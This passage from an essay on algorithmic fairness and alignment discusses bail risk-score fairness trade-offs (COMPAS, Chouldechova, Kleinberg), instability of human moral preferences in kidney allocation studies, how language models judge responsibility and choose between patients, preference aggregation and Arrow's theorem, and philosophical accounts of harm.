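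Lazar is generally optimistic about models' moral reasoning but thinks coherence still needs the most work. His lab took statements that describe outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most choiceworthy, and had models choose between each version and an unrelated statement. A model with coherent values should pick more choiceworthy versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, compared with 10% for a model that had not gone through the later stages of training. Models were more coherent on topics close to their alignment training than on topics far from it. If that pattern holds, they are least dependable on the unusual cases that a random sample of past files is likely to miss.

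Part of the objection therefore no longer applies to reasoning models, which are good at describing what matters in a moral case, even a cluttered one. It remains uncertain whether the reasons they give determine their recommendations, and that question is more important to a judge deciding whether to follow one. She can at least check for obvious failures by having a clerk run the burglary file again, once with a different law firm's name on the letter and once with a different attendance record. If changing the name changes the recommendation, or changing the attendance record does not when it clearly should, she has good reason to ignore the paragraph of reasons.

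## Fairness standards that cannot all be met at once

A judge may want to know whether a risk score is fair before relying on it, but people mean different things by "fair". Procedural fairness concerns how a court reaches its decision, for example whether the defendant got a hearing and whether the same rules applied to everyone. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, which in bail cases means who goes home, who goes to jail and who is harmed by the court's mistakes.

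The burglary defendant can have a procedural complaint even if everybody with a 7 gets the same treatment, for example if nobody tells him what went into his score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, discusses why he might be owed an explanation. An explanation would help him find and correct mistakes, and some philosophers think respect for him requires one even if it had no practical use. Such records do contain mistakes. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that when the American newsroom ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to criminal records, 3.75% of the matches in a random sample of 400 cases were wrong because someone had entered a name or date of birth incorrectly.

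Distributive fairness divides further into equality and proportionality, the two parts of fairness in Moral Foundations Theory. Equal treatment can conflict with equal outcomes. For example, if every burglary defendant gets the same $500 bail, only those who have $500 go home. A risk score fits awkwardly with proportionality, because merit depends on what the defendant has done, while the score estimates what he might do.

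Nearly everyone agrees that courts should treat like cases alike, but applying that principle requires deciding which cases are alike. Two defendants may be alike because they have the same risk score, or because both would stay out of trouble if released. The best-known dispute about risk scores was over which of these comparisons to use.

### The COMPAS dispute

In a 2016 analysis, ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores that people received in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 with their arrests over the following two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest. Such a prediction is called a flag below.

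COMPAS did not use race as an input, but its error rates differed between Black and White defendants. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for White defendants (349 of 1,488). The miss rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom it had not flagged, was lower for Black defendants, at 28%, than for White defendants, at 48%.

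Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison. It instead compared positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are arrested again. By ProPublica's own count, this was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so flagged defendants in both groups were roughly equally likely to be arrested again. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was taking the perspective of its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly flagged.

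Other critics thought the cut-off was too low and that only scores above 7 should count as high risk, which would leave the burglary defendant without a flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that large gaps in the error rates remained at this higher cut-off. At the lower cut-off, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. They were still 1.72 times as high even after she adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and severity of the charge.

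The data also contained a processing error that raised the two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error made flags look more reliable than they were, but it had little effect on the false positive and miss rates, on which ProPublica based its complaint. Both sides had therefore described the tool more or less correctly.

### Why equal error rates and equal reliability conflict

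The conflict comes from the base rate, the share of a group that gets arrested again, whether or not the tool flagged them. In Chouldechova's data, it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. She showed that a simple identity connects the base rate to the measures ProPublica and Northpointe used.

Take a group of N defendants with base rate p.

1. In this group, pN people get arrested again. The tool flags all of them except those it misses, which gives pN × (1 − miss rate) correct flags.
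2. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. If PPV is 60%, for example, 40 wrong flags accompany every 60 correct ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not get arrested again gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

**False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − miss rate)**

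If a tool has the same PPV and the same miss rate in two groups, only the first factor can differ between them, and it differs whenever the base rates do. The false positive rates then differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or misses every true case.

Suppose the county has two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, and 1,000 defendants come from each. The base rate is 50% in Northside and 20% in Southside. In both, the tool has a PPV of 60% and a miss rate of 30%.

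| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| – flagged | 350 | 140 |
| – missed | 150 | 60 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 800 |
| – wrongly flagged | 233 | 93 |
| – not flagged | 267 | 707 |
| All flags | 583 | 233 |
| PPV | 350/583 = 60% | 140/233 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 233/500 = 47% | 93/800 = 12% |

The identity gives the same rates, since 1 × 2/3 × 0.7 is about 0.47 and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.7 is about 0.12. Among people who would have stayed out of trouble, those from Northside are four times as likely to be flagged as those from Southside.

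Chouldechova points out that a developer can choose which measure to leave unequal. For example, the developer could keep the PPV at 60% and lower Northside's false positive rate to 12% by flagging fewer people there. Northside's miss rate would then have to rise to 82.5%, so the tool would miss about 412 of the 500 people who get arrested again.

Another option is to equalise the error rates and let the PPV vary. If the false positive rate and the miss rate were both 30% in each neighbourhood, a flag would be right 70% of the time in Northside but only 37% of the time in Southside. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best approach, at least in some cases. A developer can do this by using a different cut-off for each group, but then two defendants with the same score get different recommendations because of where they live, which many people would call procedurally unfair.

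### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags, but the judge sees a score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 70%, say, 70% get arrested again.
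- Balance for the positive class: people who get arrested again have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not get arrested again have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all of these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of those who get arrested again and y the average score of the rest. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). If x is 0.6 in both neighbourhoods, y has to be 0.4 in Northside and 0.1 in Southside. The values of y can match only if the base rates do, or if x is 1, which means that everyone who gets arrested again scored 100% and everyone else scored 0%.

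If base rates are equal, the conditions can all be met, but the scores may still not be useful. A court could meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but the judge would learn nothing about any defendant from it.

The problem is older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) notes that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all be met at once.

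### How severe the conflict is in practice

An impossibility proof about exact equality may not matter to a court that would accept a small gap. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities and found many models that were approximately fair by several conflicting measures. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The two findings are compatible because groups in real data often have fairly similar base rates. If Southside's base rate were 45% instead of 20%, equal error rates of 30% would give a PPV of 66% there and 70% in Northside, a gap most judges could accept.

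Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how much unfairness is left when a score cannot meet every condition. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole and that the outcome is yes or no. They then add up the differences in calibration and in average scores between the groups, with weights, and show that the total equals

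**mean squared error × [P(Northside | arrested again) − P(Northside | not arrested again)]**

when applied to the two neighbourhoods. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the score and what happened. In the example, people from Northside make up 71% of those who get arrested again and 38% of the rest, so the bracket is 0.33. Elzayn and Goldin call the total an unfairness budget. A developer who keeps accuracy the same can only move unfairness from one measure to another, while a more accurate score reduces the total. On the COMPAS data, methods that improved one fairness measure tended to worsen another and increase the total.

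So a court that cares about fairness has a reason to want a more accurate tool, which is more hopeful than the usual view that fairness and accuracy trade off. But the budget is a net sum, so unfairness to one group can cancel out unfairness to the other, and Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that this makes the unfairness acceptable. The simple link to accuracy also need not hold for outcomes with more than two values. They construct an example in which a score predicts imperfectly but is fair by all these measures, even though the groups' average outcomes differ. For yes-or-no predictions of a new arrest, the budget is unlikely to approach zero soon. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly only about 64% of the time.

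Smola and Smola are more pessimistic about audits. They prove that passing any finite checklist of fairness criteria cannot certify that a model is fair, even when base rates are equal. In their framework, a model meets a criterion when the average of some quantity is the same in both groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some quantity will have different averages, so there is always another criterion that the model fails. Many of these failures would not matter morally. For example, a model would fail a criterion if Northside defendants were a year older on average. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a vendor's certificate of fairness, but a weak reason to think that every tool treats people unfairly. Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is possible.

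### Reasons for choosing one standard over another

The theorems show that when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, any tool will fail some reasonable test of fairness, so a court has to choose which tests to meet. They do not show that the options are equally good, so the choice is not just a matter of taste. Some options are clearly worse than others. For example, no court should use a coin toss, even though it has equal error rates across groups. It flags half of the people in every group, so its false positive rate and miss rate are both 50% in Northside and in Southside.

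One way to choose a standard is to consider what the tool is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that equal false positive rates matter for detention, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, calibration matters more, because without it the doctor cannot use the score properly. This distinction is sensible, but bail decisions made with a risk score have features of both cases, since the judge can jail people and also has to interpret a number. If she learns that a flag is right 70% of the time in Northside and 37% in Southside, she has a reason to take a defendant's address into account, which equal error rates were supposed to make unnecessary.

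Philosophers disagree about which measure best captures fairness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their positions. Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires only one of the proposed statistical measures, calibration within groups, because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. Lily Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups. The burglary defendant lives in Northside, but he may also be 24, a father and a roofer. An imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every such group, so the same score will still be different evidence about members of some of them.

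Babic and Johnson King think that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they compare the ratio of false positives to misses. Northside has 233 false positives and 150 misses, and Southside has 93 and 60, so the ratio is about 1.6 in both. By this measure, the tool treats the neighbourhoods equally despite the fourfold difference in false positive rates. COMPAS does not treat Black and White defendants equally by the same measure. ProPublica counted 805 false positives and 532 misses for Black defendants, compared with 349 and 461 for White defendants, so the tool erred towards flagging Black defendants and towards not flagging White defendants. Hellman considers such a difference a sign of possible unfairness, not proof of it, because the ratio also depends on the base rates. If the first tool had false positive and miss rates of 30% in both neighbourhoods, the ratio would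 be 1 in Northside and 4 in Southside.

All of these measures use recorded arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose that 500 people in each neighbourhood commit a crime after release, but police patrol Northside heavily and catch all 500, while they catch only 200 in Southside. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 20%, as before, although people reoffend at the same rate in both neighbourhoods. The tool would then be equally reliable at predicting arrests but quite misleading about crime. The gap in this example is extreme, but many crimes do go unsolved. In FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from different groups at different rates, comparing error rates may be as misleading as comparing PPVs.

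The selective labels problem also makes false positives hard to count among detained defendants. Statistical parity, which means flagging the same share of each group, avoids this difficulty because it only requires counting flags. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. In the example, statistical parity would require the tool to flag more people from Southside, fewer from Northside, or both, even if the difference in base rates were real.

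But a real difference can result from past injustice. If Northside has more crime because the city denied its residents decent schools and jobs for decades, courts that act on an accurate score pass some of that injustice on to a new generation of defendants. Hellman argues that this gives courts a moral reason not to act on the score, though other reasons can outweigh it. A Southside shopkeeper whose store gets robbed may find those other reasons more persuasive. Weighing wrongful detention against new crimes involves questions of harm as well as fairness.

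Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result holds however someone arrives at the estimates, including by human judgment, so none of this is an argument for going back to judges without scores. A judge who relies on her experience also makes errors about who is dangerous, but her error rates are harder to count because she doesn't write down a probability for each defendant. She may also be less consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Albright's finding that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

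In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) objects to treating the problem as a choice among formulas. In his view, the dilemma arises because people analyse a single decision in isolation, and he proposes looking at the social conditions behind it and at what happens to people afterwards. For bail, this could mean changing what a flag leads to. If flagged defendants got a ride to court and help finding work, the 233 people wrongly flagged in Northside would have little reason to complain. The false positive rates would still be 47% and 12%, but the difference would matter much less. This is the most attractive option where it is available, though some defendants are dangerous enough that the court will still have to decide whether to detain them.

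### Justifying the standard to those who lose by it

Suppose the county's contract requires flags to be equally reliable in both neighbourhoods, and the vendor delivers a tool whose flags are exactly 60% reliable in each. The tool is then functionally aligned with that requirement, and an auditor would find nothing wrong.

The burglary defendant comes from Northside and would not have been in trouble again. He is jailed after being flagged, and he asks why Northside defendants who would stay out of trouble have a 47% chance of being flagged when the same kind of defendant in Southside has a 12% chance. The audit doesn't answer his question because it shows only that the vendor kept its promise, not why the county wanted that promise.

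The county may have a decent answer, which is that equal false positive rates would have meant either missing another 262 people in Northside who went on to get arrested, or letting the same flag mean different things in different neighbourhoods. He could reply that the police stop people on his street every night, and that the county should fix its arrest data before using it to predict what he will do. People disagree about such replies, partly because they disagree about what a fair allocation is. Because this is an argument about reasons, the county still owes him its side of it even when the vendor's numbers are perfect.

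## Whose moral judgments a system should match

The county could ask people which decisions seem right to them and build software that gives the same answers, instead of arguing about formulas. It would then have to decide whose answers to use. The judge, the burglary defendant and the shopkeeper disagree, any of them might answer differently next week, and all of them could be wrong.

Researchers have studied this problem in detail with kidney transplants. There are fewer donated kidneys than patients who need one, and patients who miss out may die waiting. In a typical experiment, people choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, and the researchers fit a model to those choices.

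### How people choose between two patients

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked each to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. In one comparison, Patient A was underweight, had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, while Patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 chose Patient A.

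Their reasons differed more than that count shows. One person found the choice very difficult and chose B for the extra years. Another chose A because ten years might be enough for a child to become a young adult, but added that they wouldn't sleep well afterwards. A third thought the pros and cons cancelled out and picked whoever had waited longest.

Participants also disagreed about which facts should count. Some gave priority to patients with dependents, while others thought this was unfair to people without children. Participants considered drinking and smoking for different reasons, either to predict whether the patient would take care of the new kidney or to judge whether the patient was to blame for needing one.

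Researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model to such choices, here with a weight β for each feature F:

**ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)**

Here A_F and B_F are the two patients' values for the feature, such as their numbers of dependents. One participant thought that losing a parent is so terrible that it makes little difference whether one child or two suffer it. The formula can't represent this view, because a single weight makes the step from one child to two count as much as the step from none to one. Half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules for at least some features.

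A more flexible model could handle thresholds, but it would still be trained only on choices. Someone who judges patients by their prospects and someone who judges them by their past conduct will both usually turn down the heavy drinker. As with attendance and employment in the bail files, their choices differ only in unusual cases, such as a patient who has stopped drinking for good.

Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information could change their minds.

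### The same question on another day

Most surveys of moral preferences ask each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Their larger study analysed responses from 52 people, who saw 60 pairs of patients per session. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

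People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, but gave a different answer 12–14% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. After each choice, participants had to confirm it or go back, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. Participants were less consistent when their other choices implied they gave the two patients similar priority, so many of the changes probably happened when the decision was close.

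This inconsistency limits how well any system can match a person. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right 86% of the time, and no model that sees only the case can do better. If the changes are independent, two answers from the same person to the same case would agree about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

The limit also applies to the vendor's reported 97% agreement with experienced judges. Suppose judges are as consistent as these participants, giving their usual ruling in 99% of easy cases and 86% of hard ones. Even a perfect model could then reach 97% only if about 85% of the cases were easy, so readers could learn rather little from the figure about agreement on hard cases.

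Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 83% of all possible pairs, compared with 78% for models of two different people, so one person's sessions appeared to differ almost as much as those of two people. More than half of the apparent change within a person could come from fitting models to a limited number of answers, because when the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed only 89% of the time.

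A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), confirmed the basic finding. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average. Some used fewer features as the study went on, while the changes in others' choices looked random.

The researchers ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. The answer depends on why the preference changed. The later preference is better evidence of what the person values if they thought harder and noticed something they had missed, but worse evidence if they were tired.

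Choices alone don't show why a person's judgments changed. Someone who stops counting obesity against a patient in the fourth session may have decided that doing so is unfair, or may be bored. A judge who has become harsher over ten years may have learned from her cases or burned out, and her rulings would look the same in the training data either way.

### How firmly language models choose

Language models have the opposite problem, as their answers vary too little. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how models from 2024 and 2025 chose between kidney patients with how people chose in earlier studies. In 14 comparisons involving age, drinking and dependents, 17% of people's answers favored the less popular patient, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the models' answers.

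When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly made the same choice as most people, but they combined the two features differently than people did. People tended to favor the younger patient over the lighter drinker, though they made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and also had a serious health condition. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

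The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in nearly all the scenarios, but most models hardly ever did, even when the researchers reworded it as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

Further training on people's decisions helped only partly. After training on 3,960 choices from 132 people, one model predicted their other choices with 77% accuracy, up from 58%. The trained models also began to flip coins, but often in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

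Comparing one model with a crowd may seem unfair, because a single doctor might be just as predictable and much of the variation in the human data comes from different people holding different views. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult the same model repeatedly. This is reasonable, because if a hundred doctors with different views all follow one model, the patients whom some of them would have favoured lose that chance.

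Copying the spread of human answers would also be a problem, because patients with the same file would get different advice for no reason. For example, if 70% of people prefer Patient A, a model would match the population perfectly by recommending A in 70% of identical cases and B in the rest. It would be better to tell the clinician that people are divided, and why.

### Judging responsibility without acting on it

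Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They tested each configuration in ten separate sessions per condition and compared its answers with those of people in an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

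In the stories, two patients need the same kidney, and the one who misses out will probably die within a year. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, and Patient A did none of these. In the first experiment, Patient B had either stopped or continued after the diagnosis. In the second, which left out diet, Patient B had always stopped, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as Patient A. This removed the forward-looking reasons to prefer Patient A and left only Patient B's past behaviour.

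| Judgment about Patient B | Scale | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour | 1–5 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| Responsible for the illness | 1–5 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney | 1–5 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Unfair to decide on the basis of the behaviour | 1–7 | 5.61 | 3.90 |
| At fault for not getting the kidney | 1–7 | 2.90 | 4.84 |

The first three rows come from the first experiment and the other two from the second. Models and people agreed almost exactly about responsibility for the behaviour, and fairly closely about the illness and the lost kidney. They disagreed sharply about fault and fairness.

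In the second experiment, people and models also chose who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and the rest preferred to decide randomly. The models chose the random option 82.6% of the time, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout, which chose Patient A almost every time and never chose the random option. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it picked Patient B in about 20% of trials.

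Hosseini and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning widens the gap. It raised the models' ratings of responsibility on the five-point scale, by 0.36 for the illness and 0.56 for the lost kidney, but it also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. The gap did widen on average, but two model families account for most of the shift. In the other five, Patient A got the kidney at most 5% of the time with or without reasoning, so there was little room for change.

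What Patient B could have known also affected models' ratings much more than people's. When the patient knew the risk, models rated responsibility for the behaviour at 6.38 out of 7. When neither the patient nor most people in the community knew and the information was hard to get, the rating fell to 3.87. People's average ratings varied by only 0.03 across these conditions. Models rated a patient who had been told that smoking was safe much like one who had no access to the facts, and whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI system made little difference to the ratings.

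The preference for choosing at random also appeared in stories about lung cancer and hip replacement. When the researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, random choice fell from 83% to 64%, so earlier answers and stories in the same session had apparently reinforced the preference.

These results seem to contradict the finding that models rarely flip coins. Hosseini and colleagues explain that patients in the earlier study differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age and dependents. In the later study, patients differed only in culpability, and most models would not use it to choose between them. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different generations of models, and only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both.

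### Failure of alignment or defensible norm

One answer is that the models failed. If the aim was to match people's judgments, they missed by a wide margin, choosing randomly over 80% of the time when two-thirds of people favour Patient A. The partial agreement could also mislead a clinician, who may see that the model rates the patient as responsible for drinking, as she does, and expect its recommendation to follow from that. And if most of the leading models give the same answer to a question that divides the public, hospitals that use them will adopt that answer without anyone having voted for it.

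The other answer is that the models applied a respectable principle. People can think that someone helped cause their own illness without thinking that they should die of it. Courts make a similar separation in bail decisions. A judge may be fairly sure that the burglary defendant did it but is not supposed to jail him before trial as punishment. Nearly three in ten people also preferred to leave the kidney to chance.

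On this view, matching the majority more closely could make the models worse. Most philosophers would think it matters whether a smoker could have known that smoking was dangerous, but this barely changed the human ratings. If that is a mistake, a model that matched the ratings would repeat it.

Some evidence suggests that the models' choices reflect a principle. In a separate run, Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning of five configurations. In 97% of the 279 trials where the model had rated responsibility high and still chose randomly, it acknowledged the responsibility in its reasoning and then set it aside for fairness. However, the researchers classified the reasoning by keyword search, and models can write reasons that did not influence their choices. The drop to 64% in fresh conversations also suggests that the models are less committed to that principle than their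 reasoning implies.

The second answer is therefore a better defence of the choice than of the models. A hospital could openly adopt and defend a policy of giving both patients an equal chance. It could also defend a policy of taking behaviour into account, though with more difficulty when prospects are equal. In either case, the hospital should know which policy its software follows, and it would not learn this by checking only whether the model agrees with clinicians about who is responsible.

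### When the decision-maker's judgment is biased

A developer could avoid these disputes by aiming to match the moral judgments of whoever uses the system, but a recruiter who thinks women make poor engineers would then get advice that reflects that prejudice.

In *It's Only Fair When I Think It's Fair*, Zipperling and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the gender bias in an AI system's recommendations matches or conflicts with the decision-maker's own. The experiment had a two-by-two design, and each participant saw only one condition. Whether the biases matched was associated with how fair participants thought the system was and how much they relied on it. The researchers conclude that a formally fair system is not enough, because people will probably override recommendations that do not fit their biases.

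Suppose hiring software recommends 50 men and 50 women for interviews, all equally qualified. The recruiter accepts 45 of the men and 30 of the women. An audit of the software would show parity between men and women, but 60% of the people interviewed would be men. If the vendor then retrained the software on the recruiter's decisions, she would override it less often and think it had become fairer.

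High reliance and high fairness ratings can therefore result from a shared bias. They are still worth measuring, because advice is no help if everyone ignores it, but they can't show that the advice is fair. Showing that requires comparing the final decisions with a standard that does not come from the recruiter.

### Three clinicians and three patients

Asking many people might cancel out individual biases, but not biases that most of them share. It also requires a way to combine their answers, for example when three clinicians have to rank three patients for one kidney.

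| | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mother | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Carpenter | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The first clinician ranks by years gained, the second by dependents and the third by waiting time:

- First clinician: student, mother, carpenter
- Second clinician: mother, carpenter, student
- Third clinician: carpenter, student, mother

The student beats the mother by two votes to one, because the first and third clinicians prefer the student. The mother beats the carpenter and the carpenter beats the student, each also by two to one. Each clinician's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no majority favourite for a system to match.

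The hospital could hold two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining patient. If the student and the mother go first, the student wins but then loses to the carpenter, who gets the kidney. If the mother and the carpenter go first, the student gets it. If the carpenter and the student go first, the mother gets it, so whoever sets the order chooses the patient. Awarding two points for first place and one for second doesn't help, because each patient ends up with three points.

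Such cycles may be uncommon. If three people each choose one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. Cycles may be rarer among real clinicians, who share many views. But a system that ranks thousands of patients will need a rule for resolving cycles, and that rule will determine who gets some of the kidneys.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Consider any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into one group ranking. It cannot meet all of these conditions:

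- If everyone prefers one patient to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two patients depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

As with the impossibility results about fairness, somebody still has to decide which demand to relax.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing whose moral judgments a system should match is a moral decision. Developers who hope to avoid moral theory by letting a system reflect what people collectively want still have to decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to collect their views and how to combine them. In the example, if a fourth clinician shared the first one's ranking, the student would no longer lose to anybody. Who is on the panel can therefore matter as much as the voting rule.

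Baum and Slavkovik add that some matters should not go to a vote. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that individuals should have the final say over certain issues. For example, even if every clinician put the carpenter first, he could still refuse the operation.

### Fair principles and negotiated standards

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks that because people will go on disagreeing about morality, the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. He thinks this does not require identifying the one true moral theory. The methods he considers include looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights, and using the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy in society.

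Almost all of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed said, without prompting, that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part in who gets a kidney. But the same people split 12 to 8 over whether to choose a patient with a dependent or one who would live longer. Shared values can rule out some very bad systems without settling the hard cases.

The veil of ignorance does not clearly settle them either. Suppose you are equally likely to be the patient who smoked or the one who never did. Your chance of getting the kidney is one half whether the hospital tosses a coin or always favours the non-smoker. To choose between the rules, you need some further reason, such as a belief about whether people should bear the consequences of their choices, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

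Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the target at all. They argue that an AI system should meet normative standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. We judge human professionals in a similar way. A good court clerk follows the standards of the job rather than predicting what the average citizen would want done with each file.

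For a kidney adviser, the standard might be to apply the hospital's published policy, point out close calls and ignore past behaviour unless the policy says to count it. Whether the models' preference for random choice is correct would then depend on whether the hospital's policy calls for a lottery. Writing down the policy and its reasons also reduces the problem of instability, because the committee does not have to change the policy whenever a member's mood affects their judgement.

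Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach needs an account of who takes part in the negotiation, what happens if they can't agree, and how to prevent the stronger parties from getting most of what they want. Patients on dialysis, for example, may be too ill to attend long meetings. Even an agreed standard will be vague in places, and whoever applies it to an unusual case will have to use their own moral judgement.

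The local teams that fill in the PSA's release matrix already do something similar, and they hear more than one side. But the burglary defendant probably wasn't at the meetings, and if the team met before his arrest, he had no reason to think its decisions would concern him.

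## Harm and the weighing of unlike losses

Any bail standard the county agrees on will have to compare losses of different kinds. The burglary defendant may lose his job and his flat if the judge detains him, while a shopkeeper may lose a week's takings if she releases him. To weigh these losses, one first needs to know what counts as a harm.

The usual definition of harm is what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if and only if it makes things go worse for them, on the whole, than they otherwise would have gone. Carlson (2018) gives a standard version that also covers benefits, so an event benefits a person who would have been worse off without it. The definition fits the case of the jailed defendant well, but it has trouble with two other kinds of case.

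### An applicant who would have lost anyway

Suppose a building firm uses software to screen applications for a crane operator job. The first step removes women, and the second removes anyone without a licence. Maria has no licence. The software rejects her at the first step because she is a woman, but the second step would have rejected her anyway. If she never learns the reason, she is no worse off than she would have been without the discrimination, so by the definition it did not harm her.

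This is an instance of preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack when a cannonball would have killed him anyway. The definition implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe. The paper solves this by asking what caused the loss, using a model with separate variables for death by heart attack and death by cannonball. A similar model of the hiring software would show that the first step caused Maria's rejection.

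Whether that rejection harmed her still depends on the baseline. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. This does him no harm if people normally keep their clubs, but it may if she was obliged to hand them over. *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* proposes that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. This baseline works poorly for hiring. A firm that does nothing hires nobody, so on a simple reading, rejecting even a licensed woman because of her sex would not harm her.

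It is easier to accept that the firm can wrong Maria without harming her. To wrong someone is to fail to give them the treatment one owes them, and the firm owed Maria an assessment that did not count her sex against her. Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless discrimination*, argue that discrimination can be wrong even when it is harmless, and that accounts based on harm miss some of what makes it wrong. Slavny and Parr look instead at the discriminator's deliberation, especially the reasons that did or did not motivate the decision. It is also common for someone to be harmed without being wronged. If a better-qualified applicant gets the job, the runner-up is worse off than she would otherwise have been, but nobody has wronged her.

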